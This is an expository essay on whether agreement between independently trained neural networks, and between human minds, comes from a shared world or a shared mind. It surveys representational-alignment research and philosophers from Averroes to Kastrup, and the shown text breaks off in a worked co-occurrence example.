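# Why Independent Systems Come to Agree: A Shared World or a Shared Mind

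## The agreement to be explained and the rival explanations

An artificial neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers until its outputs suit its task. Networks trained on different kinds of data can come to represent similar relationships. For example, a network trained only on photographs and another trained only on text will both usually represent dogs as more similar to wolves than to cars. *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* (Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers, 2025) found this kind of agreement when comparing 33 vision models with 27 language models. For many sets of categories, the pattern of similarities was enough to match images with their descriptions, without using any captioned images.

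Agreement between people raises a similar puzzle. Two people schooled on different continents agree that seven and five make twelve, and two strangers who walk into a room agree that there is a table in it. The ordinary explanation for the strangers' agreement is that there is a table. A rarer explanation is that their minds are not wholly separate, but take part in one mind or draw on one mental medium. Such explanations are easier to test against each other in networks, because an experimenter can look inside a network, copy it and control what it learns from.

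### Representations and how to compare them

Inside a network, an input becomes a list of numbers, each measuring how strongly one artificial neuron responds. This list, also called an embedding or a vector, is the network's representation of the input, and similar inputs get similar lists.

Researchers cannot compare two networks' lists directly, because the lists may differ in length, and even lists of the same length point in arbitrary directions. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) points out that if the same algorithm is trained twice on the same data, the vector for "cat" will point in a different direction each time, because each run starts from random numbers. The relations between "cat" and everything else stay the same, so researchers compare those instead. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) computes the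 inner product of the lists for each pair of inputs (multiply entry by entry, then add), which is large when the lists point the same way. The table of all these values is the network's kernel, and representational alignment is the degree to which two kernels match. Ilia Sucholutsky, a researcher at New York University, described it in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) as "measuring the similarity of similarities".

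For example, suppose an image network represents each of three items with two numbers, and a text network represents each with three. Real networks use thousands of numbers for each input.

| | Image network | Text network |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| wolf | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |
| car | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6, 0) |
| similarity of dog and wolf | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| similarity of wolf and car | 0 | 0.36 |
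| similarity of dog and car | −0.6 | 0 |

The lists have nothing obvious in common, yet both networks rank the three pairs in the same order. Each item also has the same nearest neighbour in both networks: wolf for dog, dog for wolf, and wolf for car. The two networks therefore score a perfect 1 on a measure that counts shared nearest neighbours, but they match only partially on one that compares the similarity values themselves.

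The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because unrelated representations also agree to some extent by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove that two unrelated representations of *n* items share, on average, a fraction *k*/(*n* − 1) of their *k* nearest neighbours. With three items and one neighbour each, this fraction is one half. This chance score is the null baseline, and an alignment score means little unless it is compared with that baseline.

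Agreement also means little until "the same" is defined. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the loosest and strictest criteria. If differences that an invertible linear transformation could remove are ignored, almost any two networks with at least as many neurons as there are test inputs will count as the same. Networks of different widths generally won't if distances must match exactly. Published studies use criteria between these extremes, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes four that applied different criteria to the same models and reached conflicting conclusions.

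### Three things called convergence

Convergence here means that systems developed separately come to resemble one another in their internal representations or their outputs. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) distinguishes representational similarity, which compares the activations of intermediate layers, from functional similarity, which compares the networks' outputs.

Systems can agree internally without giving the same answers, and can give the same answers without agreeing internally. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, found that internal agreement was concentrated in the layers that process the question, before the model settles on an answer. It was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. Conversely, two pocket calculators with quite different designs will give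 the same sums.

Agreement on correct answers is also weak evidence of a special connection between two systems, since competent systems tend to reach the right answer. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore examined the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. It found that the two often gave the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did so more often.

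Agreement among human minds is a separate question. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines representational alignment broadly enough to cover people, brains and machines, and traces the question about people back to John Locke, who wondered whether one could ever find out that two people see colours differently. Psychologists mostly treat a person as a black box and infer the representation from behaviour, such as judgments about which objects are alike, so most of the evidence about people concerns outputs. Two people who sort paint samples identically might still differ in what they experience, and anyone who argues from aligned networks to a mind that all people share has to justify the step from one kind of agreement to the other. Agreement about arithmetic may also need a different sort of explanation from agreement about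 furniture, because a table can act on the eyes of both strangers in the room and the number twelve can't.

### What "independently trained" can mean

Two systems are usually called independent if nobody copied parameters between them, trained one on the other's outputs, or trained the two together. Some pairs that look separate fail even this test. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP, a family of vision models that learn from pictures together with text, aligns with language models more closely than other vision models do, which is unsurprising given its training on text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that on one benchmark, two of Meta's Llama models chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. The paper attributes this to shared ancestry, because one of the models, which handles images as well as text, appears to derive from a language-only relative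 of the other.

Pairs that pass the test may still share much. Quanta Magazine explains that if two networks learn from the same dataset and become more similar, they may only be getting better at capturing the quirks of that dataset. Agreement is stronger evidence if the networks learned from different datasets, and stronger still if they learned from different types of data. But different types of data can contain similar information. Alexei Efros, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objects in the same article that the Wikipedia pictures and captions Huh used to compare vision and language models contained very similar information by design.

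Ramidi and Scharp extend this doubt. A standard photograph records light of roughly 380 to 780 nanometres because human eyes detect that band. People usually take photographs from eye level, and compression software discards detail that people tend not to notice. Sound recordings use sampling rates chosen for human ears. Archives of photographs and prose are therefore both shaped by the same species and the conditions of one planet. On this reasoning, no two existing networks are independent in every respect. They can be independent only with respect to particular factors, such as data, design, training objective, ancestry or human selection, and the strength of a claim of convergence depends on which of these factors differ between the networks compared.

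The word "independent" can also mislead. In probability theory, two outcomes are independent when learning one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. Systems that have never interacted can easily fail to be independent in this sense. Two thermometers from different factories don't influence each other, but if they hang in the same room, their readings rise and fall together.

### Four explanations

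The least interesting explanation is that the agreement comes from chance or faulty measurement. Many measures give a positive similarity score even to two random models that have never seen data, and Maria Brbić, one of the scientists behind the null-baseline result, asks why they should in EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* Gröger and colleagues found two reasons why scores are inflated. Wider networks score higher by chance when the number of test inputs is limited, and deeper networks score higher because researchers compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. To correct for both, the team shuffles the items in one network so that they no longer match the items in the other, and recomputes the score many times. After this correction, the growing agreement in overall geometry that earlier work had reported largely disappeared,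 but agreement about which items are neighbours remained, across images and text.

Comparisons of outputs have the same weakness. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a claim that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. The original comparison was with answers to unrelated prompts, and much of the similarity came from the models answering the same prompt. In both cases, bad measurement explains much of the reported agreement, but not all of it.

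On the shared-reality account, systems agree because each models the same world. Huh and colleagues' Platonic Representation Hypothesis is the standard statement of this account for networks. It holds that images and text are two projections of one world, Z. Dogs and wolves resemble each other both in photographs and in what people write, so a network that models either kind of data well learns the resemblance. The account also has some support from fields where captions and camera conventions play no part. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* reports that seven independently developed models of atoms organise atomic environments in similar ways, despite differences in design and data.

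Dragons are a problem for the claim that the world produces the agreement. The English word "dragon" sits near "serpent" and "monster", the Portuguese word sits near "serpente" and "monstro", and pictures of dragons fall into the same arrangement. People produced this agreement by telling stories and painting pictures, since there were no dragons to cause it. Ramidi and Scharp use the case against the further claim that shared structure reveals what is fundamental in reality.

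The shared-origin account holds that systems agree because they share human-made data, design, training methods or ancestry. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. It suggested three causes, all consistent with this account: overlapping text from the public internet, similar fine-tuning on human feedback, and similar architecture. Architecture alone may produce a surprising amount of agreement. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, untrained models scored 0.864 on a common alignment measure, while trained models scored only 0.612. The paper attributes the untrained models' score to their shared design. Some of that score could also come from the inflated baseline that Gröger and colleagues describe, so it can be hard to distinguish the effect of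 a shared origin from a flaw in the measure.

The shared-reality and shared-origin accounts can both be true. Ramidi and Scharp combine them by proposing that things occur together in the world, people experience them together, and so the words and images people make occur together too. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) combine the accounts differently. An organism's "umwelt" is the part of the world it can sense and act on. They argue that systems align to the extent that they share constraints, such as senses, goals, resources and data, and not because they are all converging on a single best model of reality. Shared constraints can produce similar solutions without a common ancestor, as when photoreceptors evolved several times independently. The proposal can be tested by examining how systems differ. Bosch and colleagues argue that the differences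 are systematic, whereas they would be errors with no pattern if every capable system were approaching one ideal representation. Their example is a bee, which sees ultraviolet but not red and would not develop human representations if it had a bigger brain.

The shared-mind account is the last of the four, and the name covers three quite different claims.

- **Channel version:** content passes between systems through a non-physical medium. For example, a network on a sealed computer would come to distinguish wolves from dogs because another network elsewhere had just learned to.
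- **Mental-source version:** the world that all systems model is itself the activity of one mind. The camera and the writer would both be registering a real dog, but the dog would be something like an episode in a universal consciousness.
- **Single-subject version:** the apparently separate systems are one thinker. Two people who add seven and five would be one subject doing one sum, which merely appears in two places.

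The mental-source version is related to analytic idealism, a recognised philosophical position. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) includes a table of worldviews that lists the basic stuff of reality as universal consciousness for analytic idealism and matter for physicalism.

### What each version does with a common cause

A common cause is one factor that produces two effects and so explains why they occur together, as the temperature of the room explains why the thermometers agree. In the shared-reality account, the world is the common cause that shapes both the image network and the text network. The mental-source version has the same causal structure and adds only that the common cause is mental.

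Alignment scores are poorly suited to settle that difference. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that alignment shows that two systems organise information alike, but not what either represents. They draw on a problem the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about brains. A brain state triggered by dogs also correlates with the light they reflect and the image on the retina, and a horse in bad light sometimes triggers it too, so correlation alone cannot determine which of these the state is about. Landau and Keren also note that Huh and colleagues can be read modestly, as claiming that models converge on a statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations, which leaves open the nature of the underlying reality. If correlation cannot determine whether a state represents a dog or the light it reflects, it is unlikely to determine whether the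 dog is material or exists in a universal mind.

The channel version adds a causal arrow from one system to the other. Its proponents can grant that the world and a shared origin explain most of the agreement. Whether these common causes explain all of it is an empirical question, which an experimenter can test by holding them fixed and checking whether the two systems still correlate. If no correlation remains, the common causes screen off the systems from each other. Any remaining correlation would count in favor of the channel once the experimenter had ruled out ordinary leaks.

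A defender of the mental-source version also answers yes to the same question, so the answer does not settle the dispute. The question hardly applies to the single-subject version. A correlation holds between two things, and a common cause explains why two effects go together, but on this version there was only ever one thinker. The dispute is then over how many thinkers there are, and using an alignment score to compare two of them already assumes an answer.

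## Philosophical arguments from agreement to a single mind

The argument that people could not agree unless they shared a mind goes back at least to late antiquity. Themistius, who wrote paraphrases of Aristotle in the fourth century, asked where people get the definitions and axioms that they all accept without having learned them. Taylor (2011), in *Aquinas and the Arabs*, quotes his answer: we "would not understand one another unless there were a single intellect" that everyone shares. Later philosophers started from agreement about a lesson, a sum or the visible world, and variously concluded that people share an intellect, a divine Reason or the subject of all experience. An opponent can reply to each version that many people, each with their own mind, may know the same thing.

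### What a teacher and a pupil have in common

Averroes (Ibn Rushd), a twelfth-century philosopher from Córdoba, gave the argument its best-known form. He worked within Aristotle's theory, on which understanding what a stone is means taking in the form of a stone without its matter. The theory assigns this to two powers. The agent intellect turns images from the senses into something a mind can understand, an "intelligible", and the material or possible intellect receives the result. Al-Farabi and Avicenna had already held that all human beings share a single agent intellect. In his Long Commentary on Aristotle's *De Anima*, Averroes added that they share a single receiving intellect too. Taylor notes that Averroes had given each person their own receiving intellect in his two earlier commentaries.

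Suppose that a teacher and a pupil both understand what a triangle is. In the passage that Taylor translates, Averroes reasons roughly as follows.

1. If what they understand is one in every way, then the pupil knows something as soon as the teacher does, which is false.
2. If what they understand is two things of one kind, then there must be something common to the two, and a mind must be able to understand that as well. It too will exist once in the teacher and once in the pupil, and so on without end.
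3. The teacher's knowledge would also have to generate a second piece of knowledge in the pupil, as one fire lights another, and Averroes thinks this impossible.
4. So what they understand must be many in one respect and one in another. It is many in the images that each person's imagination supplies, and one in the intellect that receives it.

On this view, a pupil can be ignorant of what the teacher knows because each has their own images, and the two can come to know the same thing because they share a single receiving intellect.

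Averroes had a deeper reason for denying that each person has their own receiving intellect. He thought that a particular thing makes whatever it receives particular too. Bronze cast as a triangle becomes one more triangle, but it doesn't understand triangles in general. If an individual's intellect received forms in this way, Averroes thought, it would hold only another particular, which someone would still have to understand.

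Thomas Aquinas replied in *On the Unity of the Intellect against the Averroists* (*De unitate intellectus contra Averroistas*, 1270). He first objects that the argument proves too much. Nothing in it depends on the knowers being human, so if it worked, it would show that there is only one intellect in the universe, which even the angels and God would have to share. His opponents believed in many immaterial intelligences, so they would not have accepted this conclusion.

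Aquinas then argues that his opponents mistake what people understand for an item inside the intellect. Someone who thinks about a stone understands the nature of the stone, which exists in the stones themselves. The item inside the intellect, which he calls an intelligible species, is the means by which they understand it, much as the likeness in the eye is the means by which someone sees a wall and not the thing they see. If people understood only the species, natural science would be about the contents of intellects and not about stones. Two people can therefore understand the same thing, each through a different species and in a separate act. A note in a Spanish edition of his *De Unitate Intellectus* quotes a parallel passage, which says that two people looking at a wall see one thing in two acts of seeing.

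Teaching then looks less mysterious. A physician assists a natural process, by warming or cooling, and the patient's own body recovers. The physician does not transfer health to the patient as fire transfers heat to water. In the same way, a teacher lays out steps that pupils could in principle have found themselves, and the pupils understand them with their own intellects.

This reply is the shared-reality account in medieval terms. The species is a representation, and several representations can have the same object, the nature of the stone. The reply also stops Averroes's regress. He had asked what makes items in two minds the same kind of item, and assumed that the answer must be a further item for some mind to understand. Aquinas can answer that both came from stones. The lists of numbers for "dog" in an image network and a text network can likewise differ in every entry, and nobody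 needs to find a third list common to both.

Aquinas also uses the example of teaching against Averroes. If everyone shares one receiving intellect, it acquires the species as soon as the teacher learns something, so the pupil has nothing left to acquire. Two people who think of a stone at the same moment would also be performing a single act of thinking. Averroes could reply that they have different images of a stone, but images only prepare the material for understanding, so the difference between the images can't turn one act into two.

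Aquinas asks the reader to imagine that all human beings shared a single eye. They would be one seer if the eye were the principal part of a person, but many if it were a tool, just as many people can use one machine for throwing stones and still be many throwers. Aquinas says the intellect is the principal part of a person and directs everything else, so with one intellect there would be one thinker and one will, and nobody could be praised or blamed separately from anybody else. Averroes's theory, which was meant to preserve the existence of many people, would then become the single-subject version of the shared-mind account.

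He is much less hostile to a single agent intellect. He doesn't think Aristotle believed in one, but he finds nothing absurd in the idea, since one sun enables all animals to see without making them a single seer.

How much Aquinas's reply achieves is disputed. Demir (2026), in *The Intelligible in Act and the Unity of Knowledge*, argues, partly following Taylor, that it rests on two premises Averroes did not share: that a universal can exist in many immaterial intellects and remain universal, and that real knowing requires the universal to be present in the individual's own soul. Demir concludes that the critique is powerful mainly for readers who already accept Aquinas's metaphysics. That seems fair if the aim is to refute Averroes's whole system. But an argument from agreement to one intellect works only if many individual minds cannot hold the same universal, so to block it Aquinas needs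 to show only that they could. Ordinary representations suggest that this is possible. Two printed maps use different paper and ink, but the same small cross stands for churches in general on both, even though the ink on each is as particular as bronze.

### Truths with nothing to look at

Aquinas's reply works well for stones, but numbers can't act on anyone's senses. Nicolas Malebranche, a seventeenth-century French priest and philosopher, based his argument on truths that we don't learn through the senses. In the tenth of his *Elucidations* to *The Search after Truth*, he says he sees that twice two is four and that one should value a friend above a dog, and he is certain that everyone else can see this too, including people in China. Since people don't find these truths by looking into each other's minds, he concludes that there must be one universal Reason which they all consult.

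The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vision in God* sets out the theory behind this, which Malebranche took largely from Augustine. He argues that truths such as "twice two is four" are the same for everyone and never change. They are relations between ideas, so the ideas must be universal and unchanging too. No finite, changeable mind could contain such ideas, which must therefore exist in God's understanding, and anyone who knows them does so through a union with that understanding. In a passage from *Translations of Malebranche* (2014), an unpublished typescript, he writes that "man is not his own light", meaning that created minds can see truths but can't produce them from their own substance.

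Malebranche holds that there are many minds with one source of ideas. This puts him closest to the mental-source version, although he places only the ideas, and not the material world, in the divine mind. A character in his *Dialogues on Metaphysics* adds that truth is available whole to each person, and that all minds feed on it without reducing the supply. Knowledge does have this feature, but it does not support a universal mind in particular, since any number of people can also look at the same star without using it up.

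John Locke had the materials for a reply in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), though he was attacking a different inference, that universal assent to a principle proves people are born knowing it. He says universal assent wouldn't prove this if people could have come to agree in some other way, and he describes how they could for arithmetic. Children don't know that three and four make seven until they can count to seven and have some idea of equality. Then they need only compare these ideas. On Locke's view, a child in Paris and a child in Beijing agree about the sum because they have compared the same ideas. He treats "eternal truths" similarly. They are eternal in the sense that any mind with the relevant ideas, at any date, will find the same relation between them, and this doesn't require an eternal mind to store them in the meantime.

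Locke also attacked Malebranche directly, in a posthumous *Examination* of the theory. He complains that nobody has explained what it is for a finite mind to see an idea in God, so that the theory only restates the fact it was supposed to explain. He adds that if people perceived only ideas, they could never find out whether the ideas resemble things. In his remarks on John Norris, an English follower of Malebranche, he asks why eyes and ears are so elaborate if God simply displays the right ideas on the right occasions. This last objection applies to perception and hardly at all to arithmetic, but the complaint about the missing explanation applies to both.

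Locke's own account has a gap, however, because he treats ideas as belonging to individual minds. If the idea of twelve in one child's mind is a different item from the idea of twelve in another's, Locke still has to answer Averroes's question and explain what makes them ideas of the same number.

In his essay "The Thought" (1918), the German logician Gottlob Frege distinguishes ideas from thoughts. An idea, in his sense, is an item in someone's consciousness, such as a pain or a visual impression, and belongs to exactly one person. A thought is what a sentence expresses and what can be true or false. If Pythagoras's theorem were an idea, you and I would each have our own theorem. We could never contradict each other about it, because we would be talking about different things, and we would have no science in common. Frege therefore places the theorem in a "third realm" of thoughts, separate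 from both physical objects and ideas. People grasp thoughts but don't make them, so the theorem was true before anyone grasped it, just as a planet existed before anyone saw it.

In an earlier essay on sense and reference, Frege imagines several astronomers taking turns at a telescope pointed at the Moon. They all observe the same Moon. The image inside the telescope depends on where the telescope stands, but every astronomer can look at it. Only the image on the retina is private. Frege likens thoughts to the image inside the telescope, since each gives only a partial view of its subject, but anyone can share it.

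Frege agrees with Malebranche that the truths of arithmetic are common, unchanging and independent of any particular person. He rejects only the assumption that such truths must exist in a mind. Without that assumption, the universal Reason isn't needed to explain how many people can know the same theorem, since they can share it in the way they share the Moon.

If thoughts exist in a third realm, it is hard to understand how anyone grasps them. A planet reflects light into telescopes, but a thought in the third realm has no effect on anyone's nervous system. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf's "Mathematical Truth" (1973) made this worry a standard objection by arguing that if numbers are abstract objects, it is unclear how anyone comes to know about them. Malebranche has to explain something too, namely how a finite mind consults an infinite one. Those who accept neither account can follow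 Locke and explain the agreement by counting. Seven pebbles and five pebbles make twelve on every continent, and most people who know the sum learned it from a teacher who already knew it. These accounts differ on what numbers are, but none requires the people who do the sum to have a single mind.

### One world and many selves

Erwin Schrödinger, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, drew a bolder conclusion from a more familiar kind of agreement. In "The Arithmetical Paradox: The Oneness of Mind", a chapter of *Mind and Matter* (1958), he starts from the observation that the conscious self appears nowhere in the scientific picture of the world. He argues that this is because the self *is* that picture, and so cannot also be one of its parts. This gives him a problem of counting, because there seem to be many selves but there is only one world.

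He sees two ways out. One is Leibniz's view that each self has its own world, sealed off from the others, and that God has arranged for these worlds to match. The other, which he finds in the Upanishads, is that there is only one self and there only appear to be many. He finds the sealed worlds intolerable and chooses the single self. In support, he says that nobody has ever experienced consciousness in the plural, and that even split personalities take turns and never appear together. He also cites the physiologist Charles Sherrington's experiments on flickering light, in which it was as if a separate observer had seen each eye's image and the two observers' minds had then combined.

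The argument uses "world" in two senses. If a self is identical with its *picture* of the world, there are as many pictures as selves. There is one world only if "world" means what the pictures depict, and Schrödinger has given no reason to identify a self with that. He himself describes the "real world" as the region where different people's private domains overlap, which still leaves more than one domain.

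To get from overlap to identity, he has to deny that there is any world apart from the picture. He does so earlier in the book, where he maintains that the world is given only once, not once as an existing thing and again as a perceived one. This rules out the obvious third option, that many selves have many pictures of one world. But he assumes this rather than deriving it from agreement, and readers who think the Moon was there before anyone pictured it have no reason to accept the assumption. His remark that consciousness never comes in the plural doesn't help, because even if there were a billion separate subjects, each would experience only one consciousness.

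Bernardo Kastrup, a contemporary idealist, also holds that there is fundamentally one consciousness, and he directly addresses the world that people have in common. In his paper *An Ontological Solution to the Mind-Body Problem* (2017), he argues for a single consciousness in steps.

1. Experience exists, so there is something that experiences.
2. No arrangement of matter could explain why anything feels like anything, so whatever experiences must be basic and not a product of matter.
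3. Brain activity goes together with experience, and brains consist of the same stuff as everything else, so the whole universe probably goes together with experience as well.
4. The laws of nature hold everywhere and physics gives reasons to treat the cosmos as one entangled whole, so there is one universal consciousness and not a crowd of small ones.
5. People nevertheless have private experiences. Psychiatry offers a model in dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has several centres of awareness, or "alters", that lack access to one another's mental contents. Each living organism is an alter of the universal consciousness.
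6. A living body is what an alter looks like from outside, and perception is what happens when the experiences surrounding an alter press on its boundary.

Agreement between observers plays no part in these steps. Kastrup discusses it earlier, among the facts he concedes are at first sight easier for his opponents to explain. He asks on their behalf how everyone can be having the same dream if the world resembles a dream. He answers that all alters are immersed in one set of thoughts, like islands in a single ocean. On this view, the inanimate world is how those surrounding thoughts appear to the alters, so two people who see the same table are registering the same activity across two different boundaries. He recognises that the universal thoughts would have to be far more orderly than anyone's private ones. His reply meets the objection, but it does so by supplying a common object outside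 both observers that affects them both, just as the shared-reality account does with a table.

The case for idealism therefore has to rest on the other steps, which are disputable. Kastrup admits that he can't refute in advance someone who expects science to explain experience eventually. His move from brains to the universe is also weaker than it looks. He says it would be arbitrary for experience to stop at the edge of brains when matter continues beyond them, yet he limits alters to living things on the grounds that metabolism is unlike anything else in nature. A physicalist could likewise limit experience to brains on the grounds that their organisation is unlike anything else in nature.

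In *The Universe in Consciousness*, Kastrup (2018) gives a separate argument for starting with one large mind instead of many tiny ones, which he borrows from the philosopher Sam Coleman. Suppose that one small subject sees only blue and another sees only red. If they combine into a subject that sees purple, neither of the original points of view survives, so small minds can't be the parts of a larger one. But it is just as hard to see how one universal mind could contain a person who sees only red. Kastrup answers that the dissociated contents are logically cut off from one another but still belong to one consciousness, like entries in a database that no index can reach. Entries in a database belong together because a single machine stores them all. In Kastrup's theory, only the unity of the universal consciousness could play the machine's role, and that unity is what the comparison was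 supposed to make plausible.

Kastrup's psychiatric evidence is also hard to reconcile with Schrödinger's. Schrödinger's argument relied on personalities taking turns, whereas Kastrup needs alters that are conscious at the same time, as people plainly are. He cites the "Miss Beauchamp" case, in which one personality apparently stayed active while another was in control.

Kastrup does not count robots or programs that converse in ordinary language as alters, because they imitate the behaviour of living things without metabolising. If he is right, two neural networks that agree are part of what living minds perceive, not two minds in agreement.

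### A space of patterns without a single mind

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, takes the opposite view of machines. In *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness*, he proposes that bodies, robots and even very simple programs all draw on a non-physical space of patterns. The work condenses a model from his 2025 preprint "Ingressing Minds".

Levin argues that anyone who keeps asking why a physical system behaves as it does will eventually reach mathematical facts that no change in the constants of physics could alter, such as the value of *e*, the base of natural logarithms. People discover these facts rather than choose them. He concludes that the physical world is already subject to something non-physical. He then suggests dropping the assumption that everything in this mathematical space is static. Some of its patterns might be active, with goals and ways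 of pursuing them, and these would be kinds of minds. On his view, a mind relates to a body as mathematics relates to physics, and someone who builds a robot or has a child provides an interface through which a pattern can enter. As evidence, he points to organisms engineered in his laboratory, whose form and behaviour were never selected for, and to unexpected abilities in simple sorting algorithms.

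Levin's proposal falls between shared structure and shared mind. The numbers at one end of the space are the sort of thing Frege meant, and the active patterns at the other end are mental. But Levin proposes many minds rather than one, and he thinks a single body houses a whole ecosystem of them. His model also differs from the channel version, because patterns pass from the space into physical systems but no messages pass between those systems. If two robots developed the same behaviour, the explanation would be that both had let in the same pattern, and the space would be the common cause of their behaviour.

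The mathematical starting point gives little support to the space of minds. Every circle has the same ratio of circumference to diameter, but nobody infers from this that circles are connected. One can accept this fact without believing in a Platonic realm, and Levin acknowledges other views of mathematics. He presents the step to active patterns as a hypothesis. He argues that patterns can be real causes, partly on the grounds that one thing causes another if changing the first would have changed the second. That test is hard to apply to the value of *e*, which he says nothing physical could change.

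In his research programme, Levin wants to compare the effort that evolution or an engineer puts into a system with the form and function that come out, and to measure any surplus, which he calls a "free lunch". A surplus would show that current models of evolution, learning or computation leave something out. It would take further evidence to show that the missing factor is non-physical, and still more to show that it has a mind.

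### Whether many knowers can share one object

The arguments differ in content, but any argument from agreement alone has to infer "there is one mind" from "many minds know one thing". That inference is invalid, because three people can read the same thermometer without being one person. It would be valid if one added the premise that whatever a mind knows exists only in that mind. If the number twelve existed only in the mind that knew it, two strangers who both knew it would have to share one mind.

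Most of the philosophers above could not use this premise, because their own theories contain a common object. In Malebranche's theory, thinkers consult the same ideas but remain distinct from God and from one another, so many knowers know one thing. Kastrup's alters perceive the same surrounding thoughts, and Levin's theory starts with many minds.

Averroes accepts a restricted form of the premise, since he thinks that a universal as such can exist only in one immaterial intellect. The number of knowers then depends on what that intellect does. If it only stores universals, many distinct people can draw on it, as readers share a library. If the intellect is itself what understands, there is only one knower, and Averroes has to accept Aquinas's consequence that two people thinking of a stone perform a single act.

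Only Schrödinger rules out a common object, and he does so by assuming that the world is nothing beyond the picture of it. Agreement does not support that assumption. Someone can find that two people agree only by comparing their accounts, and two separate people looking at one table would also give matching accounts.

The shared-reality account would face a harder problem if people agreed in detail with no common object, upbringing or teaching to explain their agreement. None of these arguments starts from such a case. Arithmetic comes closest, but Frege's thoughts, Locke's counting and schooling all remain possible explanations.

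## How modelling the same world could produce agreement

Two people can know the same town and still organise it differently in their minds. If one thinks of it by bus route and the other by rent, two shops that are close together for one can be far apart for the other. Modelling the same world is therefore not enough to explain why two systems represent it alike. The shared-reality account also has to explain why systems that perceive the world through different senses should organise it in the same way.

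Huh and colleagues started the current debate in 2024 with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, images and text are both projections of the world Z, and a network that models either one well ends up with a model of the statistics of Z. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows on a wall and take them for the whole of reality. The shadows correspond to the training data.

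The hypothesis goes further than an older idea, the Anna Karenina scenario, named after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike. In that scenario, all networks that perform well represent things in the same way, possibly just because they rely on the same convenient trick. Huh and colleagues add that the shared representation is a statistical model of the reality behind the data.

### Why the range of solutions might narrow

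Huh and colleagues propose three pressures that could push networks towards one representation: many tasks, large capacity and a bias towards simplicity.

Each extra task rules out some representations. A network that only has to distinguish dogs from cars could do so by detecting wheels. If it also has to distinguish dogs from wolves, and running dogs from sleeping ones, detecting wheels is not enough, and fewer representations will work for all three tasks.

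Capacity matters because a small network may be unable to express the best solution. Two small networks may then settle on different compromises, whereas two large ones are more likely to be able to express the best solution. This assumes there is a single best solution and that training tends to find it.

Huh and colleagues argue that deep networks tend towards simple fits to their data, and that this tendency gets stronger as networks grow. In their view, this is why large networks don't diverge, even though many convoluted fits to the same data are possible.

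Ramidi and Scharp object that these pressures explain why agreement might increase, but not why there is any to begin with. That seems too harsh on the argument from many tasks, since two networks would have to agree to some extent if only a few representations could do the job. The larger gap is that those few solutions need not be about the world. Networks that fit the same unrepresentative dataset would also have few possible solutions. Huh and colleagues reply that with more data, fitting the dataset comes closer to fitting the process that generated it. But if people chose what to photograph and write down, that process includes people. Huh and colleagues themselves allow that researchers' preference for human-like systems may have contributed to the convergence.

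Simplicity has a similar problem, because what counts as simple depends on the starting vocabulary. A puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman shows this, though Ramidi and Scharp use it differently, to question whether familiar categories are fundamental. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald that anyone has seen is both green and grue, yet nobody expects emeralds first seen in 2051 to be blue. Green seems the simpler category to us, but someone who started with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue and observed before 2050, or green and not) would need a two-part definition for "green". A network's architecture and training method play the role of a starting vocabulary, so networks of similar design may favour the same solutions because of their shared origin.

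### From events to matching similarities

The pressures make convergence plausible without specifying what the networks converge on. For that, Huh and colleagues give a derivation in an idealised world.

1. The world is a sequence of separate events, *z*₁ to *z*ₜ, which follow some unknown probability distribution.
2. Each sense is a one-to-one function from events to observations. The same event always produces the same picture, and different events produce different pictures.
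3. Some events tend to happen close together. Take all pairs of observations that fall within a short window of time. P(*a*,*b*) is the probability that such a pair consists of *a* and *b*, and P(*a*) and P(*b*) are the probabilities of each observation on its own.
4. A "contrastive" learner receives pairs of observations. Some really occurred close together, and the trainer assembled the others at random. The learner has to tell which are which. It gives each observation a list of numbers, and the inner product of two lists serves as its estimate of the log odds that the pair is real.
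5. A real pair consists of *a* and *b* with probability P(*a*,*b*), and a random pair does so with probability P(*a*)P(*b*). The correct log odds are therefore log[P(*a*,*b*)/(P(*a*)P(*b*))], plus a constant that depends only on how many real and random pairs the trainer mixes together. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of *a* and *b*. It is positive if they occur together more often than chance would produce, and negative if they do so less often.
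6. Because each sense is one-to-one, two pictures occur together exactly as often as the two events behind them, and so do the two matching sounds. A learner trained on pictures and a learner trained on sounds therefore approach the same inner products, which means the same kernel.

As an invented example, suppose a camera and a microphone both record every event on a mountain road, where the only events are a dog, a wolf or a car passing. Someone picks out fifty pairs of events that happened close together and enters each pair in a table in both orders, which makes a hundred entries.

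| | dog | wolf | car | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| wolf | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| car | 4 | 4 | 72 | 80 |

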